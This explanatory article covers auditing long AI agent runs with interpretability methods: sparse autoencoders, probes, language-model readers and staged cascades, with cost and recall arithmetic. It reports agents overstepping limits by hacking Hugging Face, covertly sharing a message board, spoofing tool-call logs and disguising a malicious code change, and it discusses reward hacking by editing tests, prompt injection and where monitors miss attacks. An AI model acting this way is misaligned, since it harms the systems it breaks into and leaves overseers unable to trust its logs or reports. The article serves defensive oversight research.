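# Auditing long AI agent runs with interpretability: coverage, candidate features and search

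## Agent runs, activations and the size of the record

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It can run commands, open files, search the web or send messages, and it chooses its next step after each result. Auditing an agent means examining its past work for conduct that its developer or user would not accept, such as cheating on a test or breaking into a system that was out of bounds. The simplest way to do this is to read the text the agent left behind. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network while it computes, lets auditors also use the numbers the model computed while producing each word. These numbers can carry information that the text lacks, but there are far too many for anyone to inspect them all.

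### An agent run, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a faulty program. The model receives the instruction as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its response one token at a time. It usually begins with a chain of thought, in which it reasons about what to try. Then it writes a tool call, such as a command to run the program's tests. Software outside the model executes the command and adds the output, which may be several pages of error messages, to the model's input. The model processes this output along with the earlier text, reasons again and makes another call. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or reaches a limit on time or length.

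An agent run is everything the model reads and writes while carrying out one task. Many papers call it a trajectory. The transcript is the text record of the run. A turn is one uninterrupted message from the model, the user or a tool. A segment is any stretch of a run, from a few tokens to several turns. Much of a typical run is text that the agent read but did not write.

Runs have grown long because agents now attempt long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. These hours are human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, likewise defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs for it. An agent may finish sooner, and expert hours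 don't convert to tokens at a fixed rate, but a longer task generally takes more turns.

An incident in July 2026 gives an idea of how large the record of agent runs can get. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside investigators into its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to share a message board. They posted over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens each.

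Three people could not read that much, so they gave most of the reading to other agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the incident. OpenAI raised the team's allowance in steps from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and the team used roughly $400,000 worth of model access. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, many of them hard to follow. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them in some of its analysis.

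The transcripts were not wholly reliable. In about 7% of them, agents had spoofed tool calls so that the log showed a different command from the one that ran, although every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot. Because both main sources were text, the investigation shows how hard it is to audit long runs from transcripts, even with a great deal of computing power, but it does not show how much the agents' internal activity would have added.

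### Activations, features and probes

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer combines the vector with information from earlier tokens and adds the result back to it. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, an activation has 3,584 numbers.

The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning. Many researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern across all the numbers. They also assume that a model can hold more concepts than an activation has numbers, because it can use directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to recover those directions. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a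 sum of only a few of them.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i)$$

Here $W^{enc}_i$ and $b^{enc}_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features:

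$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Each $W^{dec}_i$ is one direction in the dictionary, called a feature. Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on total feature activity, which drives most of the $f_i(x)$ to zero. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with between one million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

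Later designs often set the number of active features directly. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained SAEs on Qwen with dictionaries of 32,768 features. Instead of ReLU and a sparsity penalty, they kept only the largest values, about 128 per token. Both approaches lose some information. The reconstruction error of their ordinary per-token SAE was about 16% of the squared size of the activations, and its features don't show what that missing part contains.

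A new feature has a number in the dictionary but no label. To label it, researchers usually show a language model the texts on which the feature was most active and ask what they have in common. Der and colleagues gave Claude the top 25 examples for each feature. The label is a guess based on the strongest cases. When Templeton and colleagues had a model score about 1,000 activations for each of four hand-picked features, the strong activations fitted the labels well and the weak ones less so. Their feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. This is a problem for auditors, because a feature that stays at zero does not prove that the concept was absent.

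A feature's label also doesn't establish what the agent is doing. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying, deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading too much into their existence, because a model can know about lies without telling them. For example, an agent that reads a news article about fraud will probably activate features for fraud.

A probe, which is simpler than an SAE, is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. The most common kind computes a weighted sum of the activation's values, using learned weights, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. To build a probe for deception, researchers collect activations from honest and deceptive passages, label them, and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. They therefore have to think of the property in advance and find examples of it. An SAE needs no labelled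 examples, and its dictionary may contain concepts that nobody thought to look for. Both methods score each token separately, so an auditor who wants one score for a turn or a run has to combine, or pool, the token scores, for example by taking their maximum or mean.

### Counting the values in one run

In an invented example, a company has stored 10,000 agent runs, each with 200 turns of 1,000 tokens, or 200,000 tokens per run. Ten of the runs contain serious misconduct, and the auditor does not know which. The table combines these numbers with the dimensions of the Qwen model and the SAEs of Der and colleagues.

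| Quantity | One run | All 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 200 | 2 million |
| Tokens | 200,000 | 2 billion |
| Scores from one probe at one layer | 200,000 | 2 billion |
| Active feature values at one layer (128 per token) | 25.6 million | 256 billion |
| Active feature values at four layers | 102.4 million | about 1 trillion |
| Raw activation numbers at one layer (3,584 per token) | 717 million | about 7.2 trillion |

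At one second each, checking the 25.6 million feature values for a single run at a single layer would take a person about 7,100 hours, or more than three working years. The text of the same run is roughly 150,000 English words, which a fast reader could finish in about ten hours. Even reading just the text of all 10,000 runs in the collection would take one person about fifty working years.

Even tracking a single feature will produce far more hits than anyone can check by hand if the feature is common. If activity were spread evenly over the dictionary, each feature would be active about 780 times per run and 7.8 million times in the collection. Real features vary widely around that average.

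Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe the same difficulty with much shorter texts in the June issue of *Circuits Updates*, an informal bulletin from Anthropic's interpretability team. They report that even short transcripts can yield thousands to millions of SAE feature activations, and that many of the features are "boring", meaning that they track syntax or specific words and have no bearing on safety. At 128 features per token, a text of just under 8,000 tokens yields more than one million activations. Der and colleagues also report that earlier workarounds, such as using contrasting prompts to isolate relevant features, had mixed success, and they propose an SAE that describes the average of a whole turn.

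At least for text, machine time is a smaller problem than judgement. At 400 million tokens a minute, the highest rate OpenAI allowed the METR investigators, models could read all 10,000 invented transcripts in five minutes. But the investigators lacked a reliable way to judge the material, and feature values add to what a person or model has to judge.

### The agent's activations and a reader's

Activations belong to the model that computed them. An auditor may study the activations that the agent's model computed as it read and wrote the run, or may give the finished transcript to a second model, the reader, and study the reader's activations. The two kinds are easy to confuse because they look alike and auditors process them with the same tools.

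Der and colleagues' experiments on stored conversations illustrate the difference. They ran Qwen over a public collection of chats between people and various chatbots. In one chat, a chatbot gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 (the right answer is 88). One of the features active in their turn-averaged SAE was labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". This is evidence that Qwen registered the error while reading, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot that wrote 95 had registered it. If a similar feature had been active inside the chatbot as it wrote the answer, an auditor would have had grounds to ask whether it knowingly gave a wrong answer.

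A reader model has only the text of the run. If the agent represented that it was in a test but wrote nothing about it, the reader might guess this from the circumstances, but the reader's activations would reflect its own guess. Only the agent's activations can show what the agent represented but did not write, and concealed reasoning is one of the main things auditors hope to find there. The agent also represents whatever it reads, so the auditor still has to check whether a feature fired on the agent's own words or on a file that a tool returned.

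The kind of audit that is possible depends on access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. Anyone who has the weights can feed the tokens from a run through the model again and get nearly identical activations, so the activations don't need to be saved during the run. For the invented collection, this avoids storing about 14 terabytes per layer, at two bytes per number. The tokens must be complete, because a lost tool output or a deleted chain of thought changes the activations that follow it. Most of the transcripts in the METR investigation lacked some small part of the agent's activity. If the model is closed, only the developer and those it gives access to can recompute the activations. Outsiders can still use a reader, which may be good at finding suspicious text, but they cannot assume that the reader's features show what happened inside the agent.

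### What the auditor has to do

In the workflow that Der and colleagues describe, researchers usually start with a transcript that already shows worrying behaviour and then ask which features were active in it. The auditor of a large collection has no such transcript to start from. If the misconduct in each of the ten bad runs filled a single turn, the auditor would have to find 10 turns among 2 million, using features that fire mostly on harmless material.

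No auditor can examine everything, so the auditor must decide how much to examine and how closely. Coverage is the share of runs, tokens, layers and concepts that an audit examines, and depth is the amount of analysis each examined segment receives. The concepts covered depend on the candidate features, which the auditor selects because they may indicate the behaviour in question. An audit can miss a bad run because the run was never scanned, because the relevant signal was at a layer that was not examined, or because no candidate feature corresponded to what the agent did.

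An audit therefore has to report the segments it found and estimate what it did not examine. Wijk and colleagues made such an estimate for one part of their data, the message board. They drew 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to the action in a transcript that had written it, and concluded that their transcripts held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This was possible because the board was a separate record of the same events. An auditor who has only the runs must make the estimate another way.

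## Dividing a fixed budget between coverage and depth

The same money can buy a crude score for every token in a large collection or a detailed study of a few turns. An audit usually needs both, because a crude score can't establish what an agent did, and a detailed study of randomly chosen turns is unlikely to find rare misconduct. The auditor therefore has to decide which parts of the runs to scan, what data to keep, and how many runs to pass on to slower but better methods.

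### Four kinds of coverage

An audit can save money by covering fewer runs, tokens, layers or concepts, but each cut loses something different. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) made all four cuts in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which studied how a model's behaviour changed as it was trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray one another. They had 6,400 runs of about 50,000 tokens each, but used 900 of them for most of the work. They counted feature activity only on tokens the agent had written, at one middle layer of a reader model, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma. For each token, they kept up to 100 of the SAE's roughly 262,000 features. After these cuts, they still had 6 billion values.

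Sampling runs is reasonable when the behaviour is common, as a trend over a whole training run is likely to be, but it works badly for rare misconduct. Sampling the same proportion (14%) of the invented collection of 10,000 runs would include an average of 1.4 of the ten bad runs, with about a 22% chance of including none.

Cutting tokens can remove a lot of irrelevant material. Yan and colleagues left out tool responses and game updates, so they didn't count features that fired on text the agent had only read. But that text may contain the source of the problem. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors for this attack that used the activation of a single token, at the end of the model's first input after the agent had received the hidden instruction. This takes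 very little compute, but it works only if the auditor knows where in the run to look.

Many probe studies use a single layer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by testing an early version of its probe. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang et al., 2026) trained probes to predict when an agent would fail its task and, after testing, chose layer 14 in one model, 20 in another and 28 in a third. A layer that works well for one property may work poorly for another, so an audit that searches for several kinds of misconduct at one layer may miss some of them.

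Adding a concept to a scan takes little compute, but preparing it takes more work because each probe needs its own training data. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved a probe trained on synthetic text by adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting of interest. They also point out that overlooked concepts become blind spots. However, scanning for more concepts produces more false alarms. If 20 probes each wrongly flag 1% of good runs, and their errors are independent, together they will flag about 18% of those runs.

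### Capturing, storing or replaying activations

An auditor can compute scores while the agent runs, save the activations for later, or recompute them from the saved tokens. Computing scores during the run takes the fewest resources. Gao found that copying out one layer's activations from Qwen2.5-7B caused no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and a delay of 0.067% when it handled eight. These figures exclude the probe's own computation, which is tiny. The disadvantage is that the probes have to be ready before the agent starts, because the activations aren't kept for testing concepts the auditor thinks of later.

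Saving the activations solves that problem but takes 14.3 TB per layer in the invented collection, or about 57 TB for four layers. The auditor can store less data, but each reduction leaves some later questions unanswerable.

| What the auditor keeps | Size for 10,000 runs | What it allows later |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from one probe at one layer | 4 GB | Trying new thresholds |
| The tokens themselves (4 bytes each) | 8 GB | Replay, given the model's weights |
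| The mean activation of each turn at one layer | 14.3 GB | New probes for whole turns |
| 128 SAE feature values per token at one layer | About 1 TB | New candidate features from the same SAE |
| Every activation at one layer | 14.3 TB | New probes and new SAEs for that layer |

Large files of activations are also slow to work with. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When they trained a probe on inputs of up to a million tokens, the activations did not fit in their processors' memory, even on large clusters. Moving the data in and out raised the cost of training to 22 times the cost with short inputs.

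Ruan and colleagues obtained their activations by replaying saved runs through the same model. Replay is faster than the original run because the model can process many existing tokens at once instead of generating its output one token at a time. It still requires a full pass through the model, which changes the usual comparison between probes and language-model readers. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probe uses about a million times less compute than a language-model monitor, but they assume that the activations are already available. Replaying all 2 billion tokens takes roughly as much compute as having the agent's model read every transcript, though one replay can supply activations for any number of probes.

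It usually makes sense for a company that runs its own agents to save probe scores during the run, keep the complete tokens, and replay only the runs that the scan flags. Replaying 108 of the invented runs means processing 21.6 million tokens, about 1% of the collection, and storing one layer of their activations takes about 155 GB. Someone who receives the transcripts only after the runs end has no saved scores, and must choose between replaying everything, sampling runs, and starting with a text classifier that needs little compute.

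### What each method costs and can detect

Once a model's activations exist, running a linear probe on them adds very little compute. A probe on Qwen-2.5-7B needs 3,584 multiplications per token, while the model uses nearly all of its roughly 7 billion weights for each token, so the probe adds about one part in two million. Published estimates are often higher because they use other models and count compute differently. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than 1/10,000 of the compute of a language-model classifier. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used 0.1% of the main model's compute as an illustrative figure because the real one was confidential.

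Scanning with SAE features takes more computation if the auditor wants the whole dictionary. For an SAE with 32,768 features, the encoder needs about 117 million multiplications per token, or 1.7% of the model's own computation. If the SAE uses the ReLU formula, the auditor can compute just the candidate features, and computing 50 of these takes as much computation as running 50 probes.

A language-model reader needs far more compute because it has to process the whole text, but it can follow a story across many turns and notice conduct that nobody described in advance. Its main difficulty is length. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic deals with this when it monitors customers who let Claude operate a computer. A model first condenses each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of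 text and images, into a structured summary of a few hundred tokens that records what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. A model then reads many of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern that cites typical interactions. It also assigns a level of harm, which determines whether a person looks at the case. Reviewers read the report first, then check the cited interactions and some random ones.

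Reading summaries together can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. One click on a website button may be an innocent test, but thousands may be advertising fraud. The system also flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, although its instructions did not precisely describe that harm. Anthropic staff compared summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether harm had occurred. These figures cover a varied sample of summaries and don't measure how often a summary left out the one bad act in a long run, which is what an auditor of agents most needs to know.

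Summaries of 300 tokens would reduce the invented collection from 2 billion tokens to 3 million, and 300 summaries would fit into one prompt of 90,000 tokens. The summariser would still have to read all 2 billion tokens. A single turn is one two-hundredth of a run, so its proportional share of a 300-token summary would be one or two tokens, and the turn will appear only if the summariser recognises it as important. This can fail, as it did in the METR investigation when one of the analysis agents described a malicious code change without making the deception clear.

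Yan and colleagues directly compared summaries with features. Their summariser reduced each Diplomacy run from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then combined the summaries from each training batch, and a stronger model used the results to propose hypotheses about how the agent had changed. To test a hypothesis, they showed language models two 250-token excerpts and asked which came from later in training, with and without the hypothesis as a hint. The hint helped significantly for 3 of 14 hypotheses from summaries, 9 of 20 from single SAE features and 26 of 29 from groups of similar features. This test favours features, because a short excerpt can show a change of language or tone but not a plan that unfolds over a whole game. Diplomacy experts rated the hypotheses from summaries highly. The two methods seem to detect different kinds of change, which is a reason to use both if the budget allows.

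| Method | Rough cost per token | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Almost nothing if activations exist | One property with labelled examples | Anything without a probe |
| SAE features | Up to a few percent of a model pass | Any concept in the dictionary | Concepts the dictionary lacks |
| Language-model reader or summariser | About one pass of the reader | Conduct visible in the text, including unexpected conduct | Unwritten reasoning, small details in long runs |
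| Activation verbalizer | Many generated tokens for each activation | A possible description of one activation | Whatever its description omits or invents |
| Causal experiment | Many repeated passes for one segment | Whether an internal signal affects the output | Everything outside the chosen segment |

The last two methods are suitable only for segments that an auditor already has reason to suspect. The most detailed method is to trace a circuit, the chain of features that leads from a model's input to a particular output. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that understanding a circuit took "a few hours of human effort" even for prompts of tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. At three hours for every 30 words, one run of 150,000 words would take 15,000 hours.

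That statement is now mostly out of date as a measure of effort. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws these circuits for popular open models and lets users explore them on a website, so researchers no longer have to build the tools themselves. Language models also do much of the labelling and reading that people used to do. The remaining work is checking the results, since someone can have a diagram without understanding it. Detailed study now takes less work, but an auditor can still apply it to only a few segments.

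### A staged audit in numbers

Quick methods make many mistakes and careful ones are slow, so auditors can use them in stages. Suppose a probe has scored all 10,000 runs, 10 of which are bad. At the threshold the auditor picks, it flags 8 of the bad runs and 1% of the 9,990 good ones. This gives about 108 flagged runs, so the precision is 7.4%. The 1% is a rate per run. If the probe wrongly flagged 1% of turns instead, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one turn in 87% of good runs with 200 turns.

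A language model then reads the 108 transcripts. It keeps 90% of the bad runs and 10% of the good ones, which leaves on average 7.2 bad runs and 10 good ones. About 17 runs go on to close study, with a precision of 42% and an overall recall of 72%. In general, if a collection has $B$ bad runs and $G$ good ones, the scan flags fractions $r_1$ and $f_1$ of them, and the reader keeps fractions $r_2$ and $f_2$ of what it receives, then

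$$\text{recall} = r_1 r_2, \qquad \text{runs for close study} = B\,r_1 r_2 + G\,f_1 f_2$$

If the auditor instead studied 17 runs chosen at random, they would contain 0.017 bad runs on average, so the chance of finding even one would be about 1.7%. Skipping the scan and giving every transcript to the reader would raise recall to 90% but, at the same error rates, would leave about 1,000 runs for close study. The scan therefore saves money on reading and removes most of the good runs that the reader would have kept by mistake.

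Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give a simple formula for the computing cost of two stages:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{scan}} + f \cdot C_{\text{reader}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of harmless cases that pass to the reader. The formula omits harmful cases because they are normally a negligible part of the total. If the scan costs 0.1% of a full reading, the hypothetical audit costs about 1.1% of a full reading. If the auditor first has to replay every run through a model as large as the reader, the scan alone costs about as much as a full reading, and the audit saves nothing.

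The next table varies the threshold of the scan while the reader's error rates stay the same. All the rates are invented.

| Bad runs the scan flags | Good runs it flags | Runs to read | Tokens to read | Runs for close study | Bad runs among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.1% | 15 | 3 million | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 of 10 | 1% | 108 | 21.6 million | 17 | 7.2 |
| 9 of 10 | 5% | 509 | 102 million | 58 | 8.1 |
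| 10 of 10 | 20% | 2,008 | 402 million | 209 | 9.0 |

Going from the strictest threshold to the next adds about 12 runs to the final stage and finds 2.7 more bad ones, so each additional bad run takes between four and five extra studies. The next step takes about 45 extra studies per additional bad run, and the last step takes about 170. Whether the extra studies are worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed run could do.

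A lower threshold can even make the audit worse if the budget for close study is fixed. Suppose the budget covers only 17 studies. At the 5% threshold, 58 runs reach the final stage, and a random 17 of them will contain about 2.4 bad runs instead of 7.2. To benefit from the wider scan, the auditor needs the reader to rank the runs accurately as well as sort them into two piles.

The auditor also can't study every token closely, because the 17 runs contain 3.4 million tokens. If the scan and the reader have each flagged a particular turn, the auditor can start with about 17,000 tokens and look at others as needed.

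The calculation multiplies 80% by 90% because the reader's 90% applies to bad runs that the scan has flagged. An auditor who measured the reader on bad runs in general could not multiply the two rates. Ruan and colleagues give the example of two filters that each let through 98% of the cases they should. Together they let through 98% if they make the same mistakes, but only 96% if they make different ones. In the invented audit, a scan that catches 8 of the 10 bad runs and a reader that catches 9 could together catch either 7 or 8.

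The reader's assumed 10% error rate on good runs may be too low for a similar reason. It only receives good runs that the probe flagged, such as legitimate security work, and it may misjudge these more often than ordinary runs. If it kept 30% of them, 37 runs would reach the final stage instead of 17.

Researchers have begun to automate these choices. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) uses a simple probability model of the available classifiers to decide which one to query next and when to stop, so users can choose the balance between expense and errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that users who know how much harm errors do can set the threshold for asking a stronger model by comparing the harm of a wrong verdict with the expense of asking. Auditors of agents rarely know at the start how harmful errors are or how often they occur, but they can estimate the error rates by running the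 whole procedure on a small collection of runs that includes some staged misconduct.

### Measured results for cascades

A cascade runs a low-compute classifier on everything and a stronger one on selected cases. Most of the evidence on cascades with probes comes from detecting dangerous requests to chatbots. This evidence is useful for estimating compute requirements, but detecting such requests is easier in some ways than auditing agents, since the harmful content is usually in the text and the inputs are often short.

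Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested cascades on requests for help with biological weapons. Using a probe or a model with one retrained layer as the first stage cut computation by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of accuracy. Some cascades were slightly more accurate than the strongest classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage removed more false alarms than real cases. They did not test the cascades against people trying to fool them, and they warn that an attack that gets past the weak first stage never reaches the strong one.

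Anthropic later built a full system on this idea. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began with a single classifier that examined each response together with the request. They then added a smaller model to screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to an updated classifier, which needed about three times as much compute as the smaller model. This reduced total compute by a factor of 5.4, although the updated classifier alone accounted for a factor of three. The smaller model used about 77% of the remaining compute because it processed everything. Replacing it with a probe, and combining a probe with the classifier in the second stage, reduced compute by a factor of more than 40 relative to the original classifier. The resulting system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic puts its compute overhead at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the previous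 generation of classifiers. According to an account published by the United Nations University, the probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges.

People spent over 1,700 hours trying to break the final system, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is good evidence that the system resists outside attackers. It is weaker evidence about recall in an audit, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges in the real traffic went unflagged.

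Kramár and colleagues report error rates in more detail. Their best cascades used a probe to decide the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to decide the rest. A cascade could beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, and one that sent 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either part by itself. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The results for the separate classifiers show how much depends on the type of input:

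| Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Linear probe that averages all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short inputs | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| False alarms, ordinary long inputs | 0.7% | 1.23% | 0.5% |
| Missed attacks, short inputs | 8.58% | 8.58% | 13.69% |
| Missed attacks, long inputs | 6.06% | 3.03% | 99.13% |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 13.51% | 26.25% | 63.32% |
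| Missed attacks, disguised by another model | 20.65% | 42.46% | 47.56% |

The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. The simple probe averages over the whole input, and it missed nearly every attack in inputs that were often close to a million tokens long. An auditor who tested the simple probe only on short examples would expect it to catch 86% of attacks and would wrongly base the budget for long runs on that figure. Even the selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, which are the ones most like agent runs. Kramár and colleagues tested only inputs to the model, so their results don't cover harmful actions that an agent takes by itself.

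The rule for choosing which cases to pass on also matters. McKenzie and colleagues detected conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They sent the cases with scores nearest the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. This cascade typically matched the language model's accuracy at a half to a third of its cost, although no cascade beat the best language model they tried. Half of their test cases were high-stakes, so cases near the median tended to be the uncertain ones. In a collection where one run in a thousand is bad, runs near the median are almost all harmless, so an auditor should send the highest-scoring runs to the reader instead.

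No cascade can correct an error that both stages make. *JEV-as-a-Judge* measured these shared errors for a pair of models that judge which of two answers is better. The cheaper model made 75 errors on one benchmark, and GPT-6 made 15 of the same errors, so even a perfect rule for choosing which cases to send to GPT-6 would have left those 15 uncorrected. In an audit, a probe and a reader probably share more errors when both depend on what the text says. A probe on the agent's own activations might catch a case that looks innocent in the transcript, but the reader could then dismiss it because it looks innocent. One way to limit this is to send the few runs with the highest probe scores straight to close study, whatever the reader concludes.

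The scan in the invented audit has 80% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is more accurate than most measured probes. At that false-alarm rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. If the scan's recall were 43%, the audit's overall recall would fall from 72% to 39%.

Gao's results for agents are worse still. One of Gao's monitors for prompt injection had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning it had a 92% chance of giving a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. But at a threshold set in advance to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which an agent had carried out the hidden instruction, and the main monitor caught 2. At a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, the main monitor caught 53%, but its actual false-alarm rate was 18.7%, probably because the test tasks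 differed from the ones Gao had used to set the threshold.

With those last figures, the scan in the invented audit would flag about 5 bad runs and 1,865 good ones. The reader would process 374 million tokens instead of 21.6 million, and about 190 runs would go on to close study, for a recall of 47%. Gao's test shows that an auditor can't work out the size of the later stages from a good AUROC, or even from the false-alarm rate for which the threshold was set. But it used one small model, one kind of attack and few positive cases, and it counted ten attempts at the same task as one case, so it doesn't predict how a probe for another kind of misconduct would perform. It is safer to run the scan on a few hundred fresh runs and count the flags before deciding how much of the budget to set aside for reading and close study.

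## Choosing candidate features for behaviours named in advance

Before scanning agent runs, an auditor has to choose which features to score. For reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend, the auditor needs features that become active when an agent does it. Searching the feature labels for "cheating" is quick but unreliable, because the labels are guesses. A better method is to compare each feature's activity on texts that show the behaviour with its activity on similar texts that don't. The auditor then tests the best features on agent runs that weren't used to choose them.

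### Writing pairs and ranking features

The auditor starts by writing contrastive pairs, in which two texts differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes 306 such pairs, used to train a probe for deception. Both texts in a pair contain the same true statement, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but it follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person in one and a dishonest person in the other. Since the statement is identical, its words can't explain a difference in activations. But neither text contains a lie, so a feature that separates these pairs may only represent having been told to be dishonest, which doesn't apply to an agent that decides by itself to hide a failed test.

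Pairs of texts for agents should look more like agent runs. For reward hacking, the two texts could be turns with the same task, tools and length. In one, the agent repairs a faulty program, and in the other, it changes the test so that the program passes.

The auditor then runs all the texts through the agent's model and records the features, preferably only on tokens the agent wrote. Each feature needs one score per text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used the feature's highest value in the text, so that the score depended less on length. The simplest way to rank the features is by the difference between their mean scores:

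$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\text{bad}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{good}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{\text{bad}}$ is the mean score of feature $i$ on texts with the behaviour, and $\bar{a}_i^{\text{good}}$ is its mean on the others. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses the size of this kind of difference to pick out features sensitive to deception. However, this can rank a noisy feature with large values above a consistent one with small values. Ma and colleagues correct for this by dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives Cohen's $d$.

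Another measure, the AUC (the same quantity as the AUROC reported for Gao's monitors), depends only on the order of the scores:

$$\text{AUC}_i = P(a_i^{\text{bad}} > a_i^{\text{good}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(a_i^{\text{bad}} = a_i^{\text{good}})$$

Suppose a feature scores 5, 3 and 0 on three bad texts and 1, 0 and 0 on three good ones. The difference of means is 2.33. The bad text scores higher in six of the nine pairs of a bad and a good text, and ties in two. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78.

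The AUC can undervalue the features that are best for finding rare misconduct. A feature that is active in 40% of bad texts and never in good ones would produce no false alarms, but its AUC is only 0.70 because most comparisons are ties at zero. It therefore helps to also rank features by the share of bad texts they flag at a very low false-alarm rate.

Some features will separate the pairs by chance. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, about 328 would pass a statistical test at the 1% level even if none were related to the behaviour. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features that pass. It also requires a Cohen's $d$ of at least 0.3, because a statistically reliable difference can still be too small to be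 useful.

### Testing the ranking on new runs

Suppose the auditor of the invented collection writes 200 pairs about tampering with tests. The auditor also stages 50 new runs in which an agent cheats because it can't pass the tests honestly, and adds 500 ordinary runs. For each feature, the auditor sets a threshold that flags 5 of the ordinary runs, or 1%. All the numbers in the table are invented.

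| Label of the feature | Mean on bad texts | Mean on good texts | Difference | AUC on the pairs | AUC on new runs | Staged runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating and dishonesty | 8.2 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 1 of 50 |
| Editing test files | 5.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 5 of 50 |
| Passing a check without doing the work | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 20 of 50 |

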